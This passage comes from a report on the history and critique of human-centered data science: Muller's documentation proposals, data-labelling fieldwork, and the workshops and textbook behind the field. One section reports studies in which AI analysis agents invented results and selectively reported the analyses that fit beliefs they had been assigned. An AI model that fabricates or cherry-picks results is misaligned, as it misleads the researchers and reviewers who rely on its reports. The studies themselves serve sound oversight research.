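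Their point about erasure matters for Muller's remedies because a deletion must reach every copy of a record and everything derived from it, and each saved version is another copy to find. Makovska and colleagues want systems that forget deliberately and accountably. One compromise would be to log that someone removed a record for safety without keeping its contents, although in a small community even that entry could identify a person.

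Muller's two papers do not report a trial of any of these tools. Boyd's (2020) dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, supervised by the workshop co-organiser Katie Shilton, asked whether such aids would help engineers notice and deal with ethical concerns in training data. Testing whether they reduce harm would also require comparing teams with and without the records and following what happened to the people affected by their models. There appears to be no such trial yet, so the case for the remedies rests on the plausible idea that people correct more mistakes when they can trace them.

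Muller's latest work on the subject concerns habits more than software. He and his co-author Morrison have written a set of "parables" from the history of science, each about a way of preparing data and how it can go wrong. They recommend a habit they call "data attention", a conscious effort to examine how data become data. The work is unpublished. Reviewers asked for a stronger analysis of data attention itself, and the two planned to resubmit it during 2026.

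### Do AI agents record their reasons?

AI agents built on language models can now do much of this data work without a person. They can clean data, run an analysis and write the report, and software can save every command they issue. Recording what was done therefore takes much less effort, but the report may still not accurately reflect the record.

In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found that some AI agents confidently reported results they had invented. The researchers therefore had a second AI model check the full transcript of each run, including the code and its output. In the main study, 3,303 of 4,946 runs passed. Results still varied widely among these runs and depended partly on the agent's instructions, so Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts along with their code and data.

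In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) measured how many of the decisions in the code also appear in the report. They used 204 of these AI analyses, all based on the football data that 29 human teams had studied in 2018, and 19 analyses by the human teams. From the written reports alone, their method recovered about 64 per cent of the AI agents' decisions and 53 per cent of the humans'. When they matched code and text directly, they classed 7 to 9 per cent of decisions as "silent", meaning the analyst carried them out in code but never stated them.

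The comparison does not establish that AI agents document their work better than people do, because there were few human analyses and the method was less reliable on them. The rate of silent decisions also roughly doubled when Balaji and colleagues used a different AI model to do the matching. More importantly for Muller's argument, they counted whether an analyst stated a decision, which can be done without giving a reason. Analysing all 223 cases used about $800 worth of AI processing.

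A report can also describe an outdated version of the analysis. In an experiment in *Inference after coding agents* (2026), about 23.5 per cent of agents edited the script containing their final analysis after they had started writing the report. Many may have updated the text to match, but a reader who has only the report cannot check whether they did.

The closest evidence on reasons comes from Miao, Pritchard and Zou's *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026). They gave agents opposing beliefs, for example about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told each to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds, logged its code, results and rationale for each, and chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results at first, but their results later diverged, and they tended to report models that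 suited their beliefs.

Reviewers who saw only a summary of the chosen analysis could not detect this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 per cent of the 160 analyses, and most human experts on the panels approved 31 of a sample of 40. The logs exposed the selection because they included the models the agents had tried but not reported. This supports Muller's case for keeping a history, though the agents kept one on the researchers' instructions. The study does not show what they would have recorded without those instructions.

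It also shows a weakness in written reasons. Two agents with opposite beliefs found almost the same negative relationship between immigration and support for welfare. One accepted it as evidence, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. A careful statistician might well give the second agent's reason, so a reader with only that agent's log would find nothing wrong. The reader would need both logs to notice that each agent had found a respectable reason to favour what it already believed.

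*Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (2026) instead restricts what an agent may change. The agent may make a repair only when there is enough evidence for it, a program can check the rule, and someone can reverse the result. It must preserve the history of each change, and may not alter a value merely because it is rare or extreme. Ten taps a day would therefore not be enough to justify changing the record for card 6.

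## What came of the workshops, and how did their organisers criticise them?

University researchers contributed all fifteen papers to the October 2020 workshop, although the organisers had also invited practitioners. The largest group of papers looked at how people produce data in particular workplaces. Kathleen Pine and Claus Bossen wrote about hospital documentation specialists, Andrew Hoffman about making biomedical data from different sources compatible, and Will Sutherland about the shared code behind data from interferometers, instruments that combine waves to make very fine measurements. Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang examined the point where labelling meets machine learning engineering. Rohith Sothilingam and Eric Yu analysed the difficulties of teamwork in data science, and Rob Procter and two co-authors discussed accountability for safe and ethical AI.

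Other papers were about people whom data science may serve badly. Dilruba Showkat and Eric Baumer asked whether outliers are "more than numbers", the same question the analyst faces with card 6 in the bus example. Katherine Weathington and Morgan Klaus Scheuerman framed harm to people as a problem for data science and, with Malinda Dietrich, they also questioned numerical "facts". Alicia Boyd and Brian Keegan wrote about an intersectional approach, which considers how race, gender and other parts of a person's position act together. The remaining five papers covered the field's lineage, the logic of giving and taking data, visualisation, the mindset that data science needs, and data science "for all".

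The organisers hoped to publish the papers through CEUR, which hosts workshop proceedings online, but put off the paperwork until after the event. The volume probably never appeared, since Muller cites the workshop proposal but no proceedings in *Configurations of Data Science Teams*.

### Who decides what a label means?

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang also had a full paper at the same conference, *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020). They did several weeks of fieldwork at two companies that label images for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets pictures, and interviewed 24 labellers, managers and computer vision practitioners. They found that clients' interests shaped the labels much more than the labellers' own opinions, which earlier research had mostly blamed for biased labels. Clients chose the categories, managers passed them down, and people at every level tended to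 treat the categories as a technical matter.

The team explained this with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose a meaning that other people then take as natural. In the bus example, the company might send its records to an outside firm and tell it to mark anyone with a thirty-day gap as lapsed. The labeller who marks card 3 helps make the data but has no say in what "lapsed" means. The workshop's claim that people make data is still true here, but it doesn't distinguish the labeller from the company that chose the definition.

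Labellers do have some influence. *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, a 2025 study of people who collect and label images, describes clients who expect them to work quickly and objectively, almost like computers, but the workers still bring biases to the data that go beyond right and wrong answers. This fits with the earlier findings, because a client can choose the categories and still leave labellers to decide what belongs in them. Two labellers in different countries could both follow an instruction to mark "formal clothing" and choose different garments.

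Muller and Strohmayer wanted people to record such decisions. In *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), Miceli, Yang and colleagues studied what happened when two labelling companies tried to keep better records. Over two and a half years, the researchers conducted 33 interviews and held five online workshops, where workers, managers and some clients discussed how to redesign the records.

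One company that the researchers call Alamo employed about 200 people in Buenos Aires, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods. It paid them the legal minimum, about $1.50 an hour in 2019. At that time its records mostly counted workers' errors, and managers turned the counts into a scoreboard that the whole company could see. The researchers objected, and Alamo later introduced a wiki for each project that described its tools, processes and lessons. Some clients found the wikis useful and asked for more. One team leader described going "from not documenting at all to documenting everything", and another no longer knew whom the documents were for.

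The workers got less out of the wikis than the managers expected. Some did not know they could read about other projects, and others had no access because clients wanted the details kept confidential. Thirteen workers and four managers discussed this over two days in October 2021. The company turned down a workers-only session, citing scheduling, so the workers may have held back some of their criticism.

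The other company, in Bulgaria, recruited most of its workers through a partner in Syria. It valued written records partly as protection against clients who added demands after agreeing a price. One client, a Nordic university, needed labelled thermal video for a system that would raise the alarm when somebody fell into a harbour. In a role-play, the university's researchers acted as the labellers and listed what they would need to know, which included many questions about categories and borderline cases. The Syrian workers also had a session without managers or clients.

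Participants at both companies wanted records to carry information both to and from workers. Workers needed to know about the task, the team and the pay, and they wanted their comments to reach the client. Muller's proposed notes on who changed what, and why, mainly help whoever receives the data next. At Alamo, low-paid workers bore much of the burden of writing such notes and could not always read the resulting records. The study did not test whether better records led to better datasets, but it gives good reason to ask who will have to keep the records.

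### How much did the workshop contribute?

Most of this research was already under way in October 2020. Miceli and colleagues did their first fieldwork in 2019 and began the interviews about documentation in August 2020. The workshop could have influenced the autumn 2021 sessions, but not the decision to study documentation. The 2020 paper by Miceli and colleagues cites Muller's interviews with data science professionals, Passi and Jackson's fieldwork and an earlier study by Scheuerman, so the workshop seems to have brought together people who already knew one another's research.

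It is harder to tell whether Scheuerman's next project came out of the workshop. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna, 2021) uses almost the same words as one of the workshop's suggested topics, but Winner's essay could have inspired both. The researchers found that the makers of computer vision datasets valued efficiency over care, universality over context, impartiality over positionality, and work on models over work on data. Positionality means the way a person's background and circumstances affect what they notice. For example, an analyst who has always worked office hours may define commuters by the rush hour without thinking of nurses on night shifts.

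The clearest borrowing was by researchers outside the group. Rothschild, Meng and colleagues (2022) organised their study, *Interrogating Data Work as a Community of Practice*, around five questions that Muller and his co-authors had published in 2019, probably in the call for the Glasgow workshop. One was who does the "cooking" if data are never raw. The researchers interviewed 19 people who worked with data for local and state governments or non-profits in large American cities. Most were experts in something else who had become their organisation's "data person". They often had outdated tools and less computational skill than data scientists, but worked hard to find out where their data came from. The researchers concluded that data scientists could learn from them.

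Miceli has since moved further towards letting workers do the research. In Data Workers' Inquiry, a project she leads, people who label data or moderate content spend two to four months investigating their own working conditions and are paid for all their hours. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli calls it an attempt to put research "in the hands of the people living the realities". The project chooses workers who already belong to unions, works councils or similar groups, so their accounts may not be typical of the industry.

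Such experiments are still uncommon. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Jungs de Almeida and colleagues (2026) write that critics have proposed many principles for better data work but few studies examine how to apply them. In their case study, journalists and activists met in workshops to label news stories about gender-related violence in several languages. They report that the workshops encouraged dialogue and made it harder to treat one group as the experts.

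### The textbook

Five of the eight organisers of the October workshop wrote the field's first textbook, *Human-Centered Data Science* (Aragon, Guha and colleagues, 2022). They describe the stages of a data science project, question them in a chapter called "Interrogating Data Science", and only then turn to techniques for building models. Later chapters cover human-centered methods, collaboration and telling stories with data. According to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, which Neff directed, the book explains how to use social science tools in data science and makes the case that algorithms can be both rigorous and ethical.

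In the University of Toronto interview *U of T expert on human-centered data science*, Guha traced the book to the 2016 workshop, although only two of the book's five authors, Aragon and Neff, had organised that workshop. Guha said that the five chose to write a textbook because students were not learning what happens in practice. The organisers of the 2022 CHI workshop wrote that discussions across the whole series had led to the book.

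Guha was more specific than the October call about how to redesign data science. In Guha's approach, a team first studies the setting where people will use its model. It then draws on existing theory about that setting, invites the people involved to interpret the model, and imagines alternatives to it. Finally, it tests the system in the field for six months to a year, rather than the six weeks that Guha said was common.

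Guha's main example was a project with child welfare services in Wisconsin. He said that if he had simply received the data, he would have built a model to predict each child's risk. Instead, he and his colleagues held workshops for about a year with researchers, department heads and case workers. They learned that the staff wanted help making sense of children's histories, so that they could look at similar past cases and see which services had worked. Guha said the changes had positive outcomes but gave no figures, so the example is better evidence that consultation can change what a team builds than that children benefited.

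Other teachers of the subject soon read the book. In the German-language article *Human-Centered Data Science*, Müller-Birn (2022) cited it when arguing that courses focused on statistics leave students unprepared for the social effects of their software.

### Is "human-centered" the right aim?

On 23 April 2022, less than two months after the textbook came out, its authors joined Tanweer and Passi in questioning the human-centered approach named in its title. Tanweer led their five-hour online workshop at CHI. In *Interrogating human-centered data science* (2022), the seven organisers wrote that earlier workshops had "not thoroughly examined their own grounds of criticism". They asked what the approach had achieved and what it might "obscure or preclude".

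One of the organisers' objections was ecological. Feminist and Indigenous thinkers have argued that people exist in relation to animals, land and objects, and that putting humans at the centre hides this. The organisers thought this point had become more urgent as researchers documented the environmental harm caused by computing. They also mentioned the moral questions that a sentient AI would raise. In the bus example, the analyst could consult the care home, the nurse and the grandparent, and still not consider how much energy the model uses or how a new route would affect a wetland.

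The organisers also objected that "the human" can hide large differences between people. They drew on Abeba Birhane and Fred Cummins, who argued in *Algorithmic Injustices* (2019) that no technology benefits all humans alike. Birhane and Cummins proposed a relational ethics, which prioritises a technology's effects on the people most vulnerable to harm from it.

Suppose a new timetable saves 900 card users five minutes a day each but makes the daily trip thirty minutes longer for each of 100 people who pay cash. The average passenger gains a minute and a half, so the change looks good for "people". It looks even better in the company's data, which leave out cash riders and so show a gain of five minutes for everyone. Someone applying relational ethics would begin with the 100 people who lose half an hour. The company might still be able to adopt the timetable, but it would have to find those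 riders and justify the change to them.

In CHI's 2022 call for papers, the organisers also asked how data science could represent several kinds of knowledge at once, given that data scientists prefer single, undisputed facts. Högberg and colleagues later proposed building more than one ground truth, which partly answers the question. A dataset can record both that card 3 lapsed and that its owner was at home with a broken leg. But if the company offers discounts to lapsed passengers, it must still decide whether to send her one.

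The organisers wanted to keep human-centered data science, which they called a powerful antidote to the belief that technology is superior to people and beneficial by default. The strongest reply to the objection about inequality comes from Guha's interview, although he was explaining the textbook, not answering the critique. He describes being human-centered as bringing in the people a system affects and working through their conflicting values. A team that does this does not need the idea of an average human, because it works with particular people who disagree.

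The Wisconsin project shows how difficult that is. Guha said participatory design lets the people affected make the decisions, but he listed researchers, managers and case workers as participants and did not mention parents or children, who had the most to lose. Birhane and Cummins's argument implies that they should come first, so it works better as a correction to human-centered practice than as a reason to give it up.

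Guha's reply does not address the ecological objection. A human-centered researcher could respond that pollution and climate change harm people, and that a proper account of human interests would include that harm. This would satisfy anyone who values the environment for people's sake, but not someone who thinks a river or an animal matters in its own right, and that disagreement is more about ethics than data science.

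The organisers planned to use the CHI workshop to start a special issue of a journal or apply for research funding, but Muller's account of the workshops and their results mentions neither. At FAccT in 2022, he, Guha, Passi, Feinberg and three others held an online session called "Designing Data in Data Science". They returned to the 2020 workshop's question of how responsible people "cook" their data to make it ready for use, though the session's description cites that workshop and also the 2022 one.

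Muller and Strohmayer returned to that question in a 2023 article that treated "data" as a verb. Besides modelling the data, analysts "data the model", changing records to suit the model they want to build, as the bus analyst does when she fills in the missing age. Muller has since come closer to the objection about inequality, writing in *Configurations of Data Science Teams* that it matters who does the counting. The ecological objection has had less influence. In the notes to *haiku for data work*, a set of poems that accompanies his research, Muller still describes all data as the product of human choices.
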